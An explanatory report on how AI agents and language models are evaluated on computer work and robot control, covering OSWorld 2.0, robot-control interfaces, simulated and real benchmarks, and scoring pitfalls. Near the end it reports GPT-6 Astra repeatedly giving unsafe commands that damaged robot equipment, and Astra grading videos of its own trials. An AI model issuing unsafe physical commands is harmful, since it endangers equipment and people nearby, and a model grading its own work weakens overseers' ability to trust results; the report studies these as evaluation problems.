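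The games also have a small, closed set of rules, and the player always finds out when it has completed a level. In ordinary life, people often can't tell whether they have succeeded. Someone who replaces a dishwasher's spray arm may not know for weeks whether the plates are getting cleaner. Because the designers avoided language and culture, the games can't test whether an agent can combine what it discovers with what it already knows. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't capture the complexity of the real world and doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

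### Tests of ordinary computer work

*OSWorld 2.0* covers some of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Its 108 tasks use ordinary desktop programs and copies of websites, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the instructions, finding receipts in an inbox, comparing them with bank records and getting an employee's details from an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. If the documents conflict, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

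The agent knows the goal from the start, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, but it has to keep track of far more. Each task has an average of 27 checks on the final result. A *partial score* gives credit for each check the agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checks would have an average partial score of 95% but would complete only about a quarter of its tasks.

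In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* reported that the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The agents were mostly good at clicking and coding, but they failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them. If a written test asked whether to check the inbox before submitting a claim, these models would surely say yes, but the test wouldn't show whether they remember to do it during a task.

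The overall score mostly measures other abilities, though, because only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working and only six require it to consult the user. An evaluator who cares about those abilities needs to look at those tasks separately, and six tasks is a small sample.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen since June, but less than on ARC-AGI-3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a completion rate of 41.7% in September. Yutori, which sells a competing agent, gives the same model a partial score of 77.9% on its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, so a model that scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games still missed more than a quarter of the available credit on office work. Small differences between these scores mean little because companies have used different versions of the test and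 different harnesses, as Steel.dev notes on its own leaderboard.

Marking is also harder than in a game, which either ends in a win or doesn't. An agent may do a task correctly in a way that the marking software doesn't recognise. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five older tests, including the first OSWorld. Two language models and two groups of people judged the recordings, and the paper concluded that 15.3% of the failures were wrongly marked or unavoidable. In 10.7% of the failures, the agent had done the task. For example, one agent correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book, but the software rejected its answer. Another 4.7% involved impossible tasks, such as reporting the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

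The error rate ranged from none in 24 on a test of business software to about 22% on two tests of web browsing. At the average rate, an agent marked as failing half its tasks would have completed about five in every 100 tasks that were marked as failures, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores. Dong and colleagues could find these errors because the recordings included screenshots and every action. But they examined only failures, so they couldn't tell how many agents had passed without doing the task.

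## How do language models fare when they control a robot?

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by pressing a few keys and clicking on squares. A robot needs much more detailed commands. The Unitree G1, a humanoid used in several recent tests, has 29 joints, and a controller that adjusts each of them 83 times a second sends about 2,400 numbers per second. People can stand up without being able to say what their muscles are doing. How well a language model controls a robot therefore depends heavily on its *control interface*, the level at which it commands the robot, which can range from motor forces to instructions for an already trained controller.

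Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study by Anthropic, tested twelve models with four kinds of interface:

1. In *direct control*, the model sets motor forces or small movements one step at a time, and sees the result before choosing the next.
2. With *code*, the model writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the program then runs by itself.
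3. With *training*, the model designs a reward and a neural network, and the network learns to move the robot by trial and error.
4. With a *trained controller*, the robot can already walk or reach for things, and the model tells it where to go or corrects what it does.

The simulated bodies included a pendulum, the four-legged Unitree Go2, the G1 humanoid, and an arm fixed to one spot in a kitchen. The researchers also let some models steer a real Go2 around their office.

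### Standing up

A legged robot falls over if its controller reacts late. Direct control would need about 83 commands a second, but without reasoning the models produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out each command. A real robot can't be paused this way, so the results only show what the models could do if they were at least 200 times faster.

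Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Neither writing a program nor training a controller for four hours helped. Newer models were somewhat better at keeping the robot upright if it started on its feet.

The four-legged robot was easier. Several Claude models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to consider the balance stable. Claude Opus 4.6 could also balance it by setting the motors directly, but couldn't make it stand up that way. When the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus never got it to stand at all.

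The models had several tries at most of these tasks, and this affected the results. To include a task that no model could have read about, the researchers invented a game like pinball, in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Hitting the ball as hard as possible works briefly, but bouncing it gently works for much longer. Older and newer models did about equally badly on their first attempts, but the newer ones then improved much more, at least when they could write a program. The newer models were better at learning from failure, which is closer to what general intelligence is supposed to be than skill on a first attempt.

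### Picking up a plate

A bolted-down arm can't fall over, so slow replies matter much less, and the simulator ran without pausing for these tasks. The model had to do tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, using commands of seven numbers that set how the hand should move, turn and grip. It wasn't given the objects' locations, but after each movement it got new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors.

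Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of them, and many models never succeeded. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and had to keep adjusting. Counting only grasps would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.6 above Mythos Preview.

One simple tool, a small red cross drawn on the image from the gripper's camera, helped a lot. The model could move the cross and look up what object was under it and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts without the cross (6%) and 16 of 50 with it (32%). Every other model also improved. Pictures that showed the distance of everything at once made little difference, although they contained the same sort of information.

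So the models seem to have had trouble turning a picture into a position they could act on. Moving the cursor is an example of what Kirsh and Maglio called an epistemic action, since it makes the next decision easier without changing the kitchen. Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed about two times in three.

### What a description leaves out

Berman and colleagues also replaced the images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of the tested models at answering questions about images. If a good description gives a model everything it gets from a picture, the change should not hurt its performance.

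Older Claude models did better with Gemini's descriptions than with the images, apparently because they interpreted images so poorly. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, and Gemini's performance dropped more. The stronger models had therefore been using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

This fits the earlier finding that text conveys less about the senses and movement than about other things, but the evidence is limited. Opus's small losses don't show that words carry nearly everything, because a model that seldom finishes a task can't have been getting much from the images, and losing them could only lower its performance slightly. The test also measures what one describer left out, rather than what language can express. Language can give exact positions, as in "The plate is 14 centimetres to the left of the gripper", but people describing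 a kitchen rarely include them. The cursor helped because it supplied that kind of fact when the model requested it.

### When to trust the controller

Usually, other software moves the robot so that the language model doesn't have to. Google's SayCan already worked this way in 2022, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Its language model could break down the task of cleaning up a spill into steps such as getting a rag. *Butter-Bench* (2025) likewise tested language models as the "orchestrator" of a home robot, the part that plans.

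Berman and colleagues tried a closer pairing by combining each language model with MolmoAct, a *vision-language-action model*. This type of neural network turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Every language model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but on the standard kitchen tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was the best of the models at moving the arm by itself, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 when paired with MolmoAct because it too often overruled movements that would have worked.

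But sometimes a model should override MolmoAct. The researchers made up three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete. Older Claude models accepted its proposals about as often as before, which suggests that they hadn't been judging them. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, but mostly couldn't find better actions. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the new tasks. With 36 attempts per model, the exact ranking is uncertain, but newer models do seem better at noticing when advice has stopped making sense, an ability that isn't specific to robots.

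### Finding the way

In another set of tests, a trained controller handled the simulated Go2's walking, while the model set how fast it walked and turned. Every so often, the model received an image from the robot's front camera. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the starting point after all the landmarks had vanished. Mythos Preview again scored highest, with 54 out of 100.

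The most useful aid was a compass, which gave the model only its heading in degrees. It raised the score in every setting tested. Models often lost track of which way they were facing.

In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands in advance, without a camera. Most models did badly at first and improved with practice, and Mythos Preview needed only one practice run to do well. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever reached the end after twenty practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a particular sequence of moves, not how to plan a route.

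The real robot made similar mistakes in less tidy surroundings. In one run, Opus 4.6 concluded that a small bin was safely to the left of the cross marking the centre of its view. The bin was straight ahead, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. Birds fly into windows for much the same reason, so growing up with a body is no guarantee against this mistake. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

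### A humanoid with hands

These models are no longer the best. GPT-6 Astra briefly led a ranking of robot models by specifying where a gripper should go, although the ranking depended on which tasks it included. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* cites a test by the nonprofit RoboCurve in which Astra used two real robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. On a fiddlier task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

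A test published in November covers a wider range of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how nine models controlled a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The test therefore didn't measure whether a language model can keep a robot upright.

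For each of ten tasks, the model first had five practice sessions in different rooms. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and programs. It then attempted the task in ten new rooms, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. This is a sensible way to test learning, because a program that works in only one kitchen will fail in the next.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Success varied sharply by task. In every navigation attempt, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Navigation and these three tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes.

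No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. Together, the nine models succeeded in 5 of 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher. They did better at lifting a box onto a shelf, but in every successful lift the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

Part of the difficulty is how little error some tasks tolerate. The need for hands doesn't fully explain it, since fitting a part onto a cart takes hands too. A robot walking to a shelf can be off by several centimetres, and a trained controller corrects small errors. A grasp can fail if it is off by a centimetre, and wet or soft objects move when touched. Laundry is particularly hard because a shirt has a different shape every time someone picks it up. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even after being told that it was fragile.

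The perfect navigation scores don't contradict the poor ones in Anthropic's study. Artificial Analysis used newer models and let them practise, and walking around some packages is easier than finding the way home from memory.

Ready-made hand skills can make the same kind of robot much more useful. Berliner Zeitung describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra controls a real G1 through five skills, including grasping and opening a drawer. Astra decides what to do and where, and a laptop calculates how the arm should move. In a kitchen it hadn't seen before, the robot threw away spoiled milk and found someone's medicine in a drawer. It also stood still for long periods while Astra thought, sometimes failed to grip objects, and overheated its finger motors. The researchers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so it's too early to say how often the system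 succeeds.

### The same jobs with and without arms

A new test called Robots' Last Exam seems at first to isolate how much difficulty a body adds. According to Sina's launch-day article *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the developers rebuilt workplaces such as cafés and shops in a simulator. The model gets an order, such as a latte, and has to work out which ingredients and machines to use. The coffee will come out wrong later if the model doesn't press the grounds firmly enough, and nothing appears on the till if it doesn't aim the barcode scanner properly.

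Nine models attempted the same 16 jobs in two ways. In one, they controlled two grippers that floated freely in the air, and a camera they could move. In the other, they controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a wheeled robot with two arms. The results were as follows:

| Model | Floating grippers | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
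| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The other six models didn't complete any job with the robot either. Sina thinks the models can already do some of the reasoning the jobs require, but fail because of the robot's body.

That is roughly right, but the comparison is between two kinds of body. The floating grippers and camera act and sense in a simulated space, so they are a simulated body too, just a very convenient one. The grippers have no elbows that could hit the counter, and they can approach a cup from any direction. The camera can go wherever the view is best, whereas a robot presumably has to see around its own arms. Switching to the robot therefore made both seeing and moving harder.

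The developers checked that every job was possible by having a program with access to the simulator's internal data complete it. Sina doesn't say whether that program used the robot or the floating grippers. If it used the grippers, some jobs might be impossible for the robot, no matter what controls it. Each run also ended when the model's budget ran out, and a body that needs more commands for the same movement uses up the budget sooner.

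Each model tried each job only once with each body. Fable's results differed between the two bodies on five jobs, and it did better with the grippers on all five. If the bodies were equally difficult, all five would favour the same body about one time in 16. The other two models also did better with the grippers, which makes chance a poor explanation. But Astra's drop from one to zero means nothing by itself, and a test that all nine models fail completely can't be used to rank them.

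The test also included 80 single steps, each of which began with everything before it done correctly. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable completed 46 of them, or 57.5%. Opus completed nearly half. Sina attributes the gap between steps and whole jobs to small errors that carry over, such as a cup in slightly the wrong place. Such errors surely happen, but the gap doesn't prove it. Eighty steps over 16 jobs suggests about five steps per job, and a model with an independent 57.5% chance at each of five steps would finish a job only

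$$0.575^5 \approx 6\%$$

of the time, or about one job in 16. Fable finished five. Perhaps some jobs were easy all the way through, or perhaps Fable noticed its mistakes and fixed them. The second explanation has some support, because Fable checked and corrected its work constantly. It spent about five hours on each job.

When the models were given whole jobs, 38% of Fable's requests involved writing programs or handling files, including programs that made the camera images clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote no programs. Between 83% and 87% of their requests were for moving, and the rest were for looking.

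To check the simulator, its developers had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, and ran the same programs on a simulated and a real two-armed robot. The real robot succeeded 85.6% of the time, and its success rates were 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated water and bags behave realistically, but we can't infer much from it about making a latte with an Astribot, which is a different robot doing a much longer job.

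### Robots that have practised

Specialised systems do far better at work they have been prepared for. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest vision-language-action model. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

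This is work in a real factory, which none of the general models in the simulated tests has done. But it is one job, and Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved a great deal over several weeks of extra training. The models in Artificial Analysis' test had only five practice sessions, so the higher score doesn't show greater intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Specialised robots also perform unevenly. Gemini Robotics 2, an earlier version than 2.5, inserted parts precisely in 89.6% of attempts with simple grippers, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed something from a lamp holder in 92% of attempts but screwed it in in only 36%. Success in one place also doesn't guarantee success in another. A roboticist interviewed in Béchard's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* said that an impressive system might fail with a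 different table, different lighting and a different sock. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many.

These systems build on language models. Epoch AI explains that Google DeepMind, Figure and others start their vision-language-action models from networks that have already learned from images and text, then train them on movement. The extra experience comes from robots or from people operating them, so the Mercedes result supports the view that bodies are very useful for acquiring physical skills, even if those bodies belong to other people or other robots.

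### Which ability is missing?

A good way to find out why a model fails is to remove one obstacle and see whether it then succeeds. Several of these experiments did that, more or less deliberately.

Even with the simulator paused to remove the need for speed, the humanoid didn't get up, so slowness can't be the only problem. On a real humanoid, though, slowness alone would guarantee failure. With an arm, slowness mostly wastes time. After RoboCurve made changes that included letting Astra send several commands without waiting for a new reply, Astra's median time for standing three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

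The cursor and the compass made perception easier, and success rose several times over for the arm and more modestly for walking. More reasoning mostly didn't help in Anthropic's study, and sometimes hurt. That is what one would expect if the models, like Opus at the bin, were reasoning from a wrong idea of where things were.

Replacing the robot's hands with a person's removes much of the problem of motor skill. Google DeepMind has come close to doing this with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that passes its instructions to another model for the movements (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). According to the company's results, reproduced in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the planner scored 60.0% when it directed a vision-language-action model on a real robot and 74.0% when it directed a person who operated the robot remotely. Human control therefore removed about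 a third of the failures. But the person may also have helped by ignoring a silly instruction or filling in a missing one, as the human partner in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment might. If so, motor skill accounts for less than a third of the failures, and the planner accounts for a larger share than the scores alone would indicate.

Some failures still look like a lack of general intelligence. One is failing to learn a hallway after twenty practice runs, which should be enough. Another is a supervisor overruling good advice and accepting bad advice, which shows poor judgement regardless of what hands it has. Fable had the same floating grippers as Astra and Qwen, so if Fable's lead holds up over more runs, it must come from how it used them.

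The mix of causes probably differs by task. Failure to stand up looks mainly like a lack of motor skill, which people don't acquire by reasoning either. Poor perception contributes a lot to failure to pick up a plate. Failure to make a latte or walk around an office has more to do with losing track of a changing situation, which the same kind of model can also do when handling an expense claim.

The laundry result is harder to explain, because every model scored zero and the score doesn't show why they failed. Artificial Analysis could give the models floating hands, then a cursor that reports distances, then a trained grasping skill, and see which of these first gets a sock into the drum. It could also ask people to load the machine by writing code for the same robot, with the same five practice sessions, since they might not get many socks in either.

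## Why are robot test results hard to interpret?

In an experiment with real robot arms in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 66% with one harness and 97% with another. Robocurve, a small company that tests other developers' AI models and robots, ran the experiment. Its backer, Y Combinator, says laboratories in the field test their own systems and publish unverified demo videos.

Robocurve's first harness made the model stop and look after every move. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, describe how it worked in October, when they tested nine models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen:

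1. The harness sends the model an instruction, pictures from three cameras and readings from the arms.
2. The model replies with a position, an angle and an opening for each gripper.
3. Other software works out the joint angles. Safety checks called *guards* then trim any command that exceeds the arms' limits or moves them too far at once.
4. The arms move, and the harness sends new pictures. This continues until the model stops, the hardware fails or the model has used up its 40 actions.

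In the three-bottle follow-up described in the previous section, Robocurve gave this harness new tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several moves in one reply. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and 10 of 10 with the new ones. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 per attempt to $12.72. Including failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $13.

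The controls probably caused most of the improvement, since the model and the task were the same. If the controls had made no difference, all five failures would have fallen in the same group of ten only about 3% of the time. But Robocurve changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped most. Both versions limited the number of replies, but not the number of movements. At five moves per reply instead of one, 40 replies let the model move the arms 200 times instead of 40, which gives it more chances to fix a bad grasp. The follow-up also covered only one task, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 66% and 97% these changes would close on the others.

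The bottle task also shows how much results depend on the setup. In October, the nine models stood a bottle upright in only 6 of 180 trials, and never stood up two. Leet and colleagues partly blame their own setup, because the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach and the harness limited how far the grippers could tilt. By November, Astra could stand up all three bottles half the time with the original controls. The newer model probably explains some of the improvement, but moving the bottles closer or allowing more replies could have had a similar effect.

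Other tests have found differences between harnesses. In a simulated test by Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a continuous Codex session, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a larger difference on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts to select objects when it controlled the arms directly, but in only 25% of attempts on an easier test when it had to choose from a list of preset motions. Ready-made skills helped Astra in the HomeBody kitchen, but they evidently don't always help. Whether they do presumably depends on whether the list contains the motion the job needs.

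### How the choice of tasks sets the ranking

GPT-6 Astra's brief lead over specialised robot models was on RoboDojo, a test with 42 simulated tasks. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks into five categories and average the category scores. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare Astra with 40 specialised models on the leaderboard. The table shows Astra's success rates beside those of DM0.5, the best of the 40.

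| Category | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Coping with new lighting, clutter and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | Exact movements, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | Completing a series of dependent steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | Acting on something seen earlier | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | Following instructions for tasks that weren't in the training data | 31.0% | 2.1% |
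| Average | | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra lost three of the five categories. Without the open category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The open category still belongs in the average, because general intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, and the designers deliberately kept these tasks out of the training data. But someone who wants a robot to put tubes in a rack should look at the precision scores instead of the average.

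The comparison wasn't quite even, either. Astra received a description of each task and how the test would score it, which the specialised models didn't get. But the specialised models had been trained with robots, while Astra had no special training for the test. The result also doesn't extend to language models in general, because GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same controls.

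Adding tasks to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, model A is better at tasks that need knowledge, and model B is better at tasks that need precision.

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange number tiles to make the largest number | 80% | 20% |
| Pick up the object that fits a description | 70% | 20% |
| Cap a pen | 20% | 60% |
| Insert a tube | 10% | 60% |
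| **Average of these four** | **45%** | **40%** |
| Fasten a clip | 10% | 60% |
| Hang a cup on a hook | 10% | 60% |
| **Average of all six** | **33%** | **47%** |

Adding the last two tasks puts B ahead, although neither model has changed. Averaging by category reduces this effect. If knowledge and precision each count for half, A still leads, by about 44% to 40%.

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* suggests that another model might have beaten Astra on RoboDojo if the test had included even a couple more tasks that Astra was weak at. This is an exaggeration for precision tasks. RoboDojo ranks models by a score that gives partial credit, and Astra led DM0.5 by 29.0 to 24.9. If the test had included two more precision tasks, and Astra had scored 0 on both while DM0.5 scored 100, Astra would still have led by 28.5 to 27.9. The choice of categories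 matters much more. Averaging by category also gives tasks in small categories more weight, so each of the six memory tasks counts twice as much as each of the twelve generalisation tasks.

The tasks also can't be separated cleanly into tests of knowledge and tests of precision. Astra arranged number tiles correctly in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model reached 5%. But it never succeeded at tic-tac-toe, which a specialised model completed 59% of the time, and missing knowledge of the rules surely doesn't explain that failure. In another game, Zhang and colleagues saw it choose the right tile to match its opponent's, yet it never completed the task. A score of zero on a task that needs both knowledge and precise movement doesn't show which was missing.

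### Success, speed and cost

On PhAIL, another robot leaderboard, the ranking of human operators, specialised models and a general model depends on whether the measure is success or speed. The ranking of language models in Robocurve's October results also depends on the measure. The score in this table includes partial credit, and a *subtask* is a stage of a task, such as getting the first of three objects into a safe.

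| Model | Average score | Subtasks per hour | Cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4% | 7.1 | $0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 42.5% | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high reasoning effort | 38.2% | 35.5 | $1.22 |

The order by speed is the exact reverse of the order by score. Paying OpenAI for faster service raised Astra's speed to 54.4 subtasks an hour, but also raised its cost to $4.51 per subtask. The best model depends on the job, because speed matters more for a robot working beside a conveyor belt than for one clearing a kitchen overnight.

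Speed can also affect success. Argon sometimes reasoned for so long with the arms stretched out that a motor overheated and ended the trial. The limit of 40 actions matters too. Leet and colleagues found that the models could usually work out the next step and made steady progress until they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo. With more actions they would almost certainly have finished more tasks, so even the average score partly measures efficiency.

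In Nvidia's simulated test, the Codex session that raised Astra's success rate to 74.8% cost about $36.40 per success, compared with $1.96 for direct control. Even under direct control, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds to reply. Two specialised models that Nvidia tested succeeded only 36.8% and 28.0% of the time, but they responded within milliseconds.

An impressive result may also leave out something that matters in practice. Understanding Robots describes a race in Beijing in which a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. At the end, the robots ran into a barrier instead of slowing down as a person would, and one caught fire.

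### Checking a simulator against reality

Simulated trials are much cheaper than physical ones, but they're useful only if they predict what real robots will do. To check this, researchers can build a simulated copy of a real setup, run several robot models on the same tasks in both, and compare the results. They need to look at the size of the scores as well as their order. A common summary is the correlation

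$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is model $i$'s score in simulation, $t_i$ is its score in reality, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ are the averages. If $r$ is 1, the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. If it is 0, there is no such relationship.

A high correlation can still mislead. Suppose four models get these scores:

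| Model | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 10% |
| C | 75% | 60% |
| D | 70% | 65% |

The correlation is 0.99, but a developer who relied on the simulator would pick C, even though D is better. The correlation is high because the simulator easily separates the two bad models from the two good ones. The simulated scores are also too high for all four models, which the correlation doesn't show. If every simulated score were exactly 30 points too high, the correlation would still be 1.

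Models that look equally good in simulation sometimes perform differently on real robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes a project in which three coding agents had to teach robots skills by writing and revising the training software. All three agents taught a simulated robot to push a T-shaped block into a marked position, but two of them failed with real robots. The researchers blame friction and unpredictable movements of the robot and the block. This is slightly different from testing one finished controller in both settings, because the results also reflect how hard it is to develop a controller in each.

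Robots' Last Exam ran the same programs in simulation and reality, but GPT-6 Astra wrote all of them, so the check supports the simulator's physics but doesn't show that the simulator ranks different models correctly. RoboDojo has 18 physical tasks as well as simulated ones, but Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't match the two sets task for task. If a model does well on one set and badly on the other, the reason may just be that the tasks differ.

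Two simulators can also give the same model very different scores. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a specialised model, succeeded 28.0% of the time in Nvidia's test and 6.9% in RoboDojo. Astra, controlling the robot directly, succeeded 66.3% of the time in Nvidia's test and 22.5% in RoboDojo. Astra did better than π0.5 in both, but neither percentage is a good guide to how often it would succeed in somebody's kitchen.

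Robot test results are hard to interpret partly because a simulator may leave out what separates good models from bad ones. In Robocurve's tests on real arms, the bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught one or closed on nothing. The better models lifted the bowl slightly to check. The weaker ones often tried again as if they had missed, which wasted their limited actions. The five better models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, and the other four in at most 25%. A simulator whose gripper reported every grasp correctly would have removed the need to check.

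### What changes between physical trials

A physical test setup can't be restored from a saved state. *Understanding Robots* explains that a person usually has to put the objects and the robot back after every run, and that robots break down or overheat. A robot can also meet conditions its developers never thought to test. One company's walking robot handled almost every floor until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

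Chen and colleagues try to keep physical trials similar by fixing the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Before each trial, the evaluator sees a transparent picture of the intended layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. This makes comparisons fairer, but a robot tested this way may still fail under different lighting.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well Astra copes with such changes in simulation, on eight pick-up tasks it had already solved. It still solved all eight when they turned the camera images upside down. It solved three tasks with only one of the three cameras, and three when its movements ended an average of 10 centimetres from where they should have. A well-maintained arm should be far more accurate than that, but somebody knocking or covering a camera is a realistic problem.

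Because of all this work, physical tests tend to be small. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that rate, testing two versions with 385 independent runs each, as in the earlier sample-size calculation, would take about a week. Most tests are much smaller. RoboDojo, for example, uses ten physical trials per task. Even ten successes out of ten leave a lot of doubt, because a robot that succeeds 74% of the time will get a perfect score in about one of every 20 sets of ten trials.

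Larger tests can still end in a near tie. Robocurve ran 120 trials of each model at each setting, and Argon finished 0.13 percentage points ahead of Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. When Leet and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their results, Argon set a new record in only 45% of the samples.

Repeating trials doesn't help if something else changes along with the model. If an evaluator tests one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may run in different light and with warmer motors. Alternating between the models would spread such changes across both.

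Robot tests can end early because equipment breaks. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They treat the trials they kept as examples, not as an estimate of Astra's reliability. Averaging those trials could make Astra look better than it is, since the damage prevented later trials that might have gone badly. Robocurve's guards reduce the risk of damage by blocking sudden large movements, but the score then depends partly on the guards.

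### What a report should state

Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* distinguishes three levels of reproducing a result. Another team has to be able to assemble the same setup, then get the system to work as intended, and finally get the same numbers. A report that gives only a model's name and a percentage doesn't allow even the first. It should state at least the following:

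- **The setup.** This includes the robot and its grippers, the cameras, the lighting and where the objects started.
- **The harness.** Readers need to know which commands and tools the model had, how many moves it could make per reply, what the guards blocked, and the limits on replies and time.
- **The preparation.** The report should say whether the model had practised the task, seen a demonstration or received a description of how to do it.
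- **The scoring.** It should give successes and attempts for each task, explain any partial credit, and say who judged the trials.
- **The failures.** It should include trials that ended in a breakdown or needed a person to step in.
- **The time and cost.** Both should cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Scoring rules can affect results more than they seem to. In October, Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra grade the videos of every trial, including its own. Robocurve also gave each trial credit for the furthest stage it reached, so a robot that stacked two bowls and then knocked them over would keep the points. RoboDojo instead has three people score each physical trial independently, without knowing which model they are watching. It also publishes the videos of leaderboard entries and lets developers appeal.

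Recordings also let other people look for errors that the summary misses. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves each trial's configuration, everything the model observed, every command it gave and why the trial ended. With this record, someone who doubts a score of 97% can check whether the model planned its moves well or just had more of them.

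## Does safe behaviour in text carry over to action?

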